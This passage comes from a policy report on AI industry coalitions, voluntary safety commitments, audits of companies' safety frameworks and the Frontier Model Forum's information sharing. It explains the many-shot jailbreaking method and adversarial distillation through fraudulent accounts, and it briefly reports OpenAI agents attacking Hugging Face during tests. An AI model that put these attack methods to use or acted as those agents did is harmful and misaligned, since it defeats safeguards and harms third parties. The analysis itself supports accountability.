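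Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models, and answered them using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently graded every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

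The average company passed on 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). None of the other ten passed on more than 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
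| Publish reports on what models can do and where they fail | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect the parameters of unreleased models | 17% or 23% |

The highest score flatters the companies. Half of them made no audio or image models, so most of those passed automatically, and the eight that did make them averaged 84%. The lowest score may be too harsh, because a company has good reasons not to explain in public how it guards its models. Still, at least one company passed on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably say more than they do. (Wang and colleagues give two averages for security because their text awards Palantir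 no marks and their tables award it full marks.)

Some questions were easy to pass. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. All sixteen also passed the question on joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger the commitment listed.

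Other promises were too vague to grade with much confidence. The companies had committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying how. Meta passed because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The companies sometimes graded themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted only what a company shared beyond its publications.

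### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was much easier to check. Each would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework sets out how a company will look for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies signed later.

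The French summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that six of the original sixteen companies had fully kept the promise, four had partly kept it and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group credited many of the published frameworks with dealing specifically with serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

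METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps its own list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early 2025 version lists eleven, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. By December 2025 Nvidia had also published a framework, bringing the total to twelve of twenty signatories. IBM and Samsung had each published something related, and METR counted six signatories that had published nothing suitable. Those six included Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Neither had a public framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral signed the Paris Call five months later.

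The deadline seems to have made a difference. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three. Six months later there were eleven, and several companies had published theirs in the last days before the summit. That timing is hard to explain without the promise. In the rest of 2025, with no deadline ahead, only one more signatory published a framework.

In Seoul, the companies promised more than to publish a document. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists nine of the twelve frameworks as having conditions for halting a release and eight as having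 conditions for halting development. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. So fourteen of the twenty signatories had not published in full what is arguably the most important part of the pledge.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a severe standard for a young industry. But they calculated that a company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

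The wording of the frameworks is more worrying than the grades. Most companies qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says it "may consider" a pause can keep its promise without pausing. Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so companies can all become a little less careful without breaking their own rules.

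The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. Rewriting a framework therefore doesn't necessarily break the promise, but weakening it without a public explanation does. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

California's SB 53 now lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives some legal force to a voluntary promise. The law also gives companies a reason to write frameworks so loose that they can hardly violate them.

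### Election fakes and AI labels

Twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive election content at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The companies promised to develop tools against AI-made fakes of candidates and officials, and to tell the public what they were doing. Within three months, policymakers and researchers were complaining that they had seen too little concrete action, CyberScoop reported.

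The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, later asked the signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Its reviewers did not check the answers against other sources, according to the appendix to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Several companies still did badly, with some reporting no progress at all and others leaving key commitments out of their self-assessments. One of the pledges was to be open with the public, so a company that reported nothing had broken at least that one.

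Some companies reported progress, but the Brennan Center concluded that outsiders often could not verify it. The accord did not require companies to report progress and set no benchmarks. AI fakes did less visible damage to the 2024 elections than many people had feared, but this is weak evidence that the accord worked, because nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without it.

Labels on AI-made images are much easier to test, since anyone can post an image and see what happens. Under the C2PA standard, the company whose tool makes the image has to attach a record of its origin, and the platform where someone posts it has to preserve the record, read it and show users a label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool attaches a record to 80% of images, the platform reads 80% of those records, and it shows a label for 80% of the records it reads. Users would then see a label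 on only about 51% of AI-made images.

In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such material, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own tools.

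Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute these results and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, said many platforms read the records but sometimes use them internally without showing them to users. That may help a platform catch fraud, but it doesn't help someone looking at a fake photograph.

A second audit in 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved, and that Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. Meta, which owns Instagram and sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to attach these records to images from its meta.ai site.

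Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored 100% on the White House promise to mark AI content, because they had published evidence of having the right tools and of working on standards. A reader who saw only that score would expect Instagram to identify far more AI images than the one in seven that it did. The low rate doesn't prove that Meta broke its word, because the promise allowed companies to use watermarks (hidden signals in the image itself) instead of C2PA records and did not oblige platforms to show a label.

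Coalition membership may not explain the improvement between the two audits. By the second audit, governments including those of California, the European Union and India had passed or were about to enforce rules on AI labels. Companies may have been preparing for these rules or responding to bad publicity from the first audit.

### Safety practice in 2026

The broadest recent assessment is the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June from published documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance.

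| Company | Frontier Model Forum member | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (through Google) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | No | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
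| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Small changes between editions, such as the 0.03-point drop that moved OpenAI from C+ to C, mean little because the Institute added two indicators and a new expert.

More importantly, the experts reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's change in February was one example. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

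The experts also looked at testing, which both the White House and Seoul commitments cover. The three leading companies have serious testing programmes and let outsiders take part. But almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use." Testing that finishes after staff have begun using a model comes too late if the model can cause harm inside the company, as happened during OpenAI's own tests in July.

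Companies object that such indexes miss much of what they do. In July 2025, Google DeepMind said its safety work extended well beyond what an earlier edition captured. The Institute partly agrees. It says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' parameters, because they rarely disclose this, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. But it also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, so an incomplete public record can make a company look better as well as worse.

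Another objection is that the Institute grades companies partly on whether they agree with it. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. A company could keep all its commitments and still lose marks on both. These two indicators are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, though, because they belong to only one of the six areas and Mistral did far worse in all six.

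### Why members score higher

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other companies in both sets of grades. On the White House commitments, its six members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. In the summer 2026 index, its four graded members took the top four places. A defender of the Forum could argue that membership makes companies more careful.

But the gap of 33.7 points combines the Forum's effect with any difference that would have existed without it. If the six members would have averaged 70% without the Forum, then it raised their scores by 4.4 points, and the other 29.3 points reflect differences between the companies themselves. Separating the two requires knowing how the members would have behaved without the Forum, which nobody has measured.

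Much of the difference probably existed already. The Forum admits only companies that publish their safety guidelines and support outside research, so it selects companies that would score well anyway. Six of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 also belong to the Forum, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

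A small part of the gap is circular. One of the 30 questions asked whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information on risks, and companies passed that question largely because they were in the Frontier Model Forum. Without it, the gap narrows from 33.7 points to 31.8.

A similar company outside the Forum would be a useful comparison, but several of the ten non-members in the White House study, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell other software. In the index, three of the five non-members are Chinese and one is French, so they work under different laws and publish for different audiences. The closest match is xAI, an American developer of frontier models. It scored slightly higher than Meta in winter 2025 and half as high by the following summer. Meta had been a member since May 2024, so joining can't easily explain why the two companies diverged two years later.

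Meta and Amazon joined the Forum in the month they signed the Seoul commitments. Both then published safety frameworks, but we can't tell whether they did so because of the Forum, the Seoul deadline or the prospect of laws requiring such frameworks.

The comparison could also understate the Forum's effect. The Forum publishes much of its guidance, so companies can use it without joining. If xAI copied a good test from a Forum paper, the public would benefit, but the gap between members and non-members would shrink.

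All these scores except those from the labelling audits depend mainly on what companies disclose. If two companies guard their models equally well, but one describes its precautions on its website and the other discloses nothing, the first gets 67% for security and the second gets 0%. Coalition membership probably encourages companies to publish such descriptions, since coalitions mostly write and publish documents. Members would then score higher even if their models were no safer.

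### Promises that changed something

We can learn more by comparing promises than by comparing companies, because only some of the joint promises were specific enough for outsiders to check whether companies kept them.

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Yes | 10 of the original 16 signatories at about the deadline; 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
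| Stop if a risk can't be kept tolerable (Seoul) | Barely, since each company sets its own threshold | 6 of 20 published conditions for halting both release and development; four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (White House) | Yes | 34% |
| Protect the parameters of unreleased models (White House) | Mostly not | 17% or 23% |
| Tell the public about work on election fakes (Munich) | Only whether a company reported, not whether its report was true | Several companies reported nothing |
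| Label AI-made content (platforms' own promises) | Yes | 33% in 2025; between 14% and 67%, depending on the platform, in 2026 |

Companies sometimes break promises even when people can check them. Half of the sixteen White House signatories scored nothing for rewarding people who report flaws, though such rewards are cheap and companies have good reason to advertise them. But checking lets people name the companies that have failed, and those companies can then improve, as four of the five platforms did after the first labelling audit. The first audit of the Munich election accord had no benchmark to compare later results with, so a second audit could not show whether the signatories had improved.

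The promises that companies kept best also required little of them. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, and a few people can write a framework full of phrases like "may consider" in a few months. We would learn much more from a case where a company gave up something valuable, such as a profitable release, because of a joint promise.

There is no well-documented case of a company restraining itself because of a joint commitment. The closest cases are decisions that companies made under their own policies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The Seoul commitments ask for this sort of restraint. But Anthropic had adopted its own safety policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and would have faced serious blame if criminals had used Mythos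 to attack hospitals or banks. It might well have made the same decision without any joint promise. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year were also their own decisions.

If a joint promise had stopped a dangerous model, outsiders would probably have heard about it, because companies are eager to publicise their safety work and this would be an excellent advertisement for the coalition. However, a company might have abandoned a project early because it could see that the finished model would cross the company's threshold, and kept quiet to avoid revealing its research.

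## What the Frontier Model Forum and similar bodies share and fund

Much of what coalitions do is pay for research, write guidance and pass on warnings. A company can support this work without holding back a profitable model or falling behind its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum is the main example among AI developers, though some of its most important work is confidential.

### The Forum's budget and who controls it

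The Forum's first tax return, which the website Siviq reproduces, covers July 2023 to June 2024. Only member companies can vote, and each appoints one director. The Forum described four of its five voting directors as independent. On this form, that means roughly that the Forum doesn't pay them or do business with them, so a director who works for OpenAI can count as independent.

The Forum took in $2 million in membership dues that year and spent just over half of it. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and its second employee the following March. Its largest costs after salaries were legal fees ($202,000) and advertising ($165,000). It had no outside audit or whistleblower policy, but said it was still writing its basic governing documents.

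The Frontier Model Forum reported that its income rose to $3 million the next year. Its membership had grown from four companies to six, so both years' totals would fit an equal fee of $500,000 per company. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one year and 61% in the other, and administration accounted for most of the rest.

These are tiny sums for the members. Microsoft reported spending $29.5 billion on research and development in the twelve months covered by the Forum's first tax return, or about $500,000 every nine minutes.

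The comparison doesn't prove that Microsoft neglects safety. Most of the $29.5 billion had nothing to do with AI risks, and the Forum's budget doesn't include the company's own safety staff or the time that members' experts spend in its working groups. A body with a small budget can also be useful. If a company spends $100 million on safety and the Forum makes that work 1% more effective, the company gains $1 million worth of safety work for a fee of $500,000.

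The Forum's budget limits what it can do by itself. The nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, had several hundred employees and was spending roughly $100 million a year by 2010. With $3 million, the Forum could not examine every new frontier model in comparable depth, even if its members wanted it to. The share of members' research budgets that goes to safety would be a better measure of their priorities, but they don't publish it.

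### What the AI Safety Fund has paid for

The Forum's tax return shows no grants because the Meridian Institute was then running the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million fund in late 2023. The Forum took over the fund after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The average grant was about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, enough to employ a small research team for about a year. Meserole (2026) told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, so his figure may include money that the Forum had set aside but not yet awarded. Not all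 of the money came from AI companies, so the philanthropists who contributed also deserve some of the credit.

The AI Safety Fund has paid for some research that could show Forum members' products to be dangerous, the kind of research that the tobacco industry's research committee largely avoided. The best example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with the fund's support. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research, and many include photographs or microscope images. The test measures whether a model could help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, which is harder to learn from a textbook.

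In April 2025 the researchers reported that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. They published this result even though it was unwelcome for OpenAI, which helped pay for the fund.

Forum members OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results from SecureBio's virology test in their safety assessments, and so has xAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced stronger safeguards against biological misuse later in 2025, but they had other evidence of the danger, so we can't say that the test caused the change.

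SecureBio gives the full set of questions only to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers, and some of the questions might help people who want to cause harm. When the Forum issued its annual report, another grantee, Nemesys Insights, had written about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but was waiting for a security review before publishing them.

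The topics the Forum lists for its grants include biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI agents and deceptive models, but not chatbots' effects on lonely or mentally ill users. That omission fits the Forum's stated focus on large-scale risks to public safety, though it means the Forum's research can't reassure anyone about more ordinary harms.

### Guidance that anyone can read

The Forum publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and using outside assessors. A March 2025 brief divided the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, show only to trusted experts or keep private. A small developer could use this guidance without paying $500,000 or employing a biosecurity team.

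However, the Forum's guidance often describes what its members already do. The Forum presented its 2024 brief on security as a baseline account of current practice, and its 2025 brief on biological thresholds as a summary of "emerging industry consensus". Such guidance helps lagging companies catch up, but it gives the leading companies little reason to improve. Members are also unlikely to approve a "best practice" that most of them don't follow.

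A newer Frontier Model Forum project could change more. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Each rating would depend on how dangerous a capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that lets a beginner break into hospital networks would get a high rating, while one that makes a model explain an old, harmless computer virus would get a low one.

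The software industry has had a common scale for ordinary security flaws since 2005. Its creators couldn't force anyone to act on the scores, but payment-card rules, for instance, now make many shops fix flaws above a certain score. A regulator or large customer could use jailbreak ratings in the same way. But the Forum has yet to show that different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is testing this and accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The announcement includes praise for the framework from representatives of five members but none from Meta's, and doesn't explain why.

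### How the information-sharing agreement works

All of the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks. It is voluntary, so a member that discovers a danger may tell the others but doesn't have to. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
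- Threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them, including who they are and how they operate.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

Anthropic's handling of many-shot jailbreaking, a technique it published in April 2024, shows how one AI company might warn others about a vulnerability. An attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers dangerous questions. After enough of them, a model often answers the attacker's own dangerous question too. Anthropic said it had confidentially told researchers at competing companies about the technique before publishing it, so they could protect their models.

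Under the agreement, a company may use the information it receives only for nine safety and security purposes, which are set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, it may turn a competitor's jailbreak into training examples that teach its own model to refuse, but it may not use the information to plan a product launch. This rule is easier to follow for jailbreaks than for dangerous capabilities. Someone who learns that a competitor's model can now carry out a cyberattack without help also learns how advanced the model is, and can't forget that when planning products. We might therefore expect companies to share jailbreaks more readily than information about their models' new capabilities.

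The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential and protect members' intellectual property. It has published summaries of the agreement but not the text, so outsiders can't check what happens to a member that leaks or misuses a warning.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum confirmed that members had used the system. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also says the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Three months later the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe any of these improvements or say how many warnings members had exchanged.

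Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish more, such as how many warnings each member sent, how long the others took to respond, and the details of a flaw once members had fixed it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' software, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The same approach would let outsiders judge whether the Forum's system works.

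The agreement's narrow membership also limits its benefit to the public. For example, if a jailbreak works on eight equally capable models, and sharing leads members to fix the six they make, an attacker can still use the other two. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies, but in May it was still describing a system limited to its six members. A larger group would leave attackers fewer unprotected models but increase the chance of a leak.

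### Warnings to competitors and reports to the authorities

The Forum wants to keep these private exchanges separate from any legal duty to report accidents. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a problem obliged them to report it to a regulator. It also thinks voluntary exchanges usually suit near misses and minor incidents better than official reports do.

The aviation programmes that promise not to punish pilots partly support this argument, but the Federal Aviation Administration takes part in the main American ones. If AI companies discuss near misses only with each other, public authorities may not learn of a dangerous pattern until after a serious accident. One solution would be to let a government safety agency see the warnings but bar it from using them to punish the senders. The Forum says it is exploring how to share with governments, and many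 of its members already talk to the US government separately.

The events of July 2026 tested these private warnings. The Forum's agreement lists "model autonomy" among the capabilities members may discuss, so OpenAI had a way to warn the others when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and others also had a way to share the similar but less severe incidents that Amodei later mentioned. A warning about even a mild case could have led another company to check whether its test environments were isolated.

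The Forum's account of its work does not make clear whether anyone sent such a warning before the public found out. The updates listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* stop in May, two months before the attack. Members may have warned each other privately, and the Forum might have good reasons not to discuss it. But the companies built the system for this sort of emergency, so a dated account of who told whom would be far more informative than another statement that sharing has gone well.

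### Pooling information about copied models

The most specific public account of information sharing through the Forum concerns a problem that affects both commercial interests and safety. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. The article relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

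The copying technique is called distillation. A developer asks a powerful "teacher" model many questions and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models, and some let customers do it for products that don't compete with theirs. Distillation is called "adversarial" when it violates the teacher company's terms of service, often through false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

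Sharing helps because a copier that Anthropic has blocked can open accounts at OpenAI the next day. If Anthropic passes on the copier's payment details, network addresses or pattern of questions, OpenAI can recognise the copier sooner. Such copying arguably fits the agreement's category of threats, which includes unauthorised access.

Meserole made the safety case to Congress in June, arguing that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not the safeguards around them. A hostile government could then use the student model for cyberattacks. If the copier also published the model's parameters, criminals could use it without worrying that a company would detect them and close their accounts. This concern is serious when the teacher model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, but weaker when the copier only wants a model that writes better advertisements.

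The commercial benefit is clear in both cases. One of Bloomberg's sources said American officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Customers who use cheaper models instead save some of that money. Blocking copiers protects the public from some dangerous models, but it also makes some harmless ones scarcer or more expensive.

Outsiders could more easily tell whether members share information for safety or to protect sales if they knew which cases members report to each other. A system designed only for safety would concentrate on attempts to copy dangerous abilities and treat American and Chinese copiers alike, while one designed to protect sales would cover any copying by a competitor. The existing system may well serve both purposes. Journalists learned about copying before they learned of any warning about biological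 weapons, but this doesn't show that members care more about copying, because people tend to keep information about weapons more secret.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the Forum, have cooperated much more openly outside it. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August.

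Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. It judged o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, to be at least as well behaved as its own models in most respects. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models resisted attempts to override their instructions well but did less well on some jailbreak tests. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes.

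A competitor is in some ways an ideal tester, because it has the expertise to find faults and no reason to hide them. Anthropic and OpenAI were rivals, and in late July Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

But both companies tested models that customers were already using, so the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. They also took part by choice, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline the next invitation, and two companies that both feared one could agree to test each other less strictly. A regular schedule of tests before release, with a promise to publish the results, would remove much of that discretion.

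### A common test with published grades

In December 2024, MLCommons launched AILuminate, a benchmark that applies the same test to many companies' models. The first version covered 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and hate. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them secret, so developers could practise on the rest but could not train a model to pass them all.

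Other AI models check how many answers break the rules, and MLCommons compares the total with that of a reference drawn from small open-weight models. A model earns "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference. If the reference breaks the rules in 1% of its answers, a model with 0.8% gets "Good" and one with 0.3% gets "Very Good". Only a model with fewer than one bad answer in a thousand gets "Excellent", and none did at launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "Very Good", GPT-4o "Good" and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, "Poor".

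These grades let customers compare products, which few of the Forum's publications do. They also embarrass a company whose model does badly. But AILuminate began by testing chatbots with single questions. A model could answer all of them safely and still misbehave when it works for hours as an agent, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. We can learn about everyday harms from the grades, but very little about the catastrophic risks the Forum's members say they fear most.

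### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Outsiders can also try to influence companies by joining a coalition. The Partnership on AI, unlike the Forum, gives non-profit organisations an equal share of board seats. Access Now, a group that defends human rights online, joined the Partnership in the hope of changing how companies behaved, but resigned in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also thought civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. By then Access Now wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, while several of the Partnership's corporate members had developed or sold facial recognition.

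A defender of the Partnership could answer that it never promised to make members adopt one group's position. A forum that includes both Amazon and campaigners against surveillance will rarely agree on a ban, but it may still help each side understand the other. The Partnership has also published criticism, warning in 2019 of serious flaws in the software American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. But its largest corporate members weren't the main suppliers of that software, so the criticism did them little harm.

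Facial recognition was a harder case because members stood to lose sales. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. All three companies had helped found the Partnership. But they acted within days of each other during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and the protests are a much likelier cause than four years of discussion at the Partnership.

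We can't infer from one resignation what most non-profit partners think. Many stayed, and some may have gained contacts or information that never appeared in a report. But Access Now's complaint was about whether companies had changed, and an equal number of board seats doesn't resolve it, because the board approves the Partnership's research plan but doesn't decide what Amazon sells.

### Who benefits from each output

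Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. A free safety report comes close to being one. A confidential warning isn't one because it excludes outsiders, though they may still benefit when the company that receives it fixes a model. Publicity mainly improves a company's reputation, whether or not the company deserves it.

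| Output | Who can use it | Evidence that it changed something | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum briefs and technical reports | Anyone | Little, since many describe existing practice | Public good |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Safety teams, regulators and researchers | Members and at least one non-member have used it | Public good, with restricted access |
| Warnings about jailbreaks and other dangers | Six members | The Forum reports improvements but gives no examples | Members' good that may also protect the public |
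| Information about copied models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least | OpenAI confirms the sharing, but not its results | Members' good, with some public benefit |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests | Anyone can read the results | They identified faults in both companies' models | Public good |
| AILuminate grades | Anyone | Customers can compare named models | Public good |
| Members' praise for the Forum's work | Mostly the members | None | Publicity |

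Some outputs, such as the Forum's new scale for rating jailbreaks, could still move from one type to another. If members publish ratings of the jailbreaks that people find in their own models, the scale will help customers and regulators see which companies have serious problems. If members use it only in private, it will be a tool for their security teams, and if they rarely use it, the announcement and its five endorsements will have been publicity.

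## What member companies ask of lawmakers

The Frontier Model Forum has promised not to lobby, but its members often do, directly and through trade associations, and some of their executives donate to election campaigns. The members' requests to lawmakers are a good test of the two sceptical arguments, since members should seek burdensome rules if they want to shut out competitors and resist them if they want to prevent regulation.

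### What policy experts say about AI lobbying

Most lobbying happens in private, so one way to study it is to ask people who watch it closely. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five were academics or researchers, six worked for American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four worked for similar groups in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

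They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and formal lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or shaping what they study | 10 |
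| Information management | Withholding awkward facts and publicising flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and favours | 4 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had no successful business to protect yet. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date. The other thought worrying about regulatory barriers made little sense when a training run costs a billion dollars.

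A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, a motive that combines the two sceptical arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer spends $10 million a year on safety tests, and a new law requires everyone to run the same tests. The leader pays nothing extra and avoids a stricter law, while a competitor that had no tests has to start spending $10 million a year.

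Agenda-setting matters most for coalitions because they can do it without lobbying. Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments. One expert called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, since governments often defer to it. When the Forum publishes a guide to the "emerging industry consensus" on biological risk, a legislator may well start from it when drafting a law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the leading companies had already written theirs.

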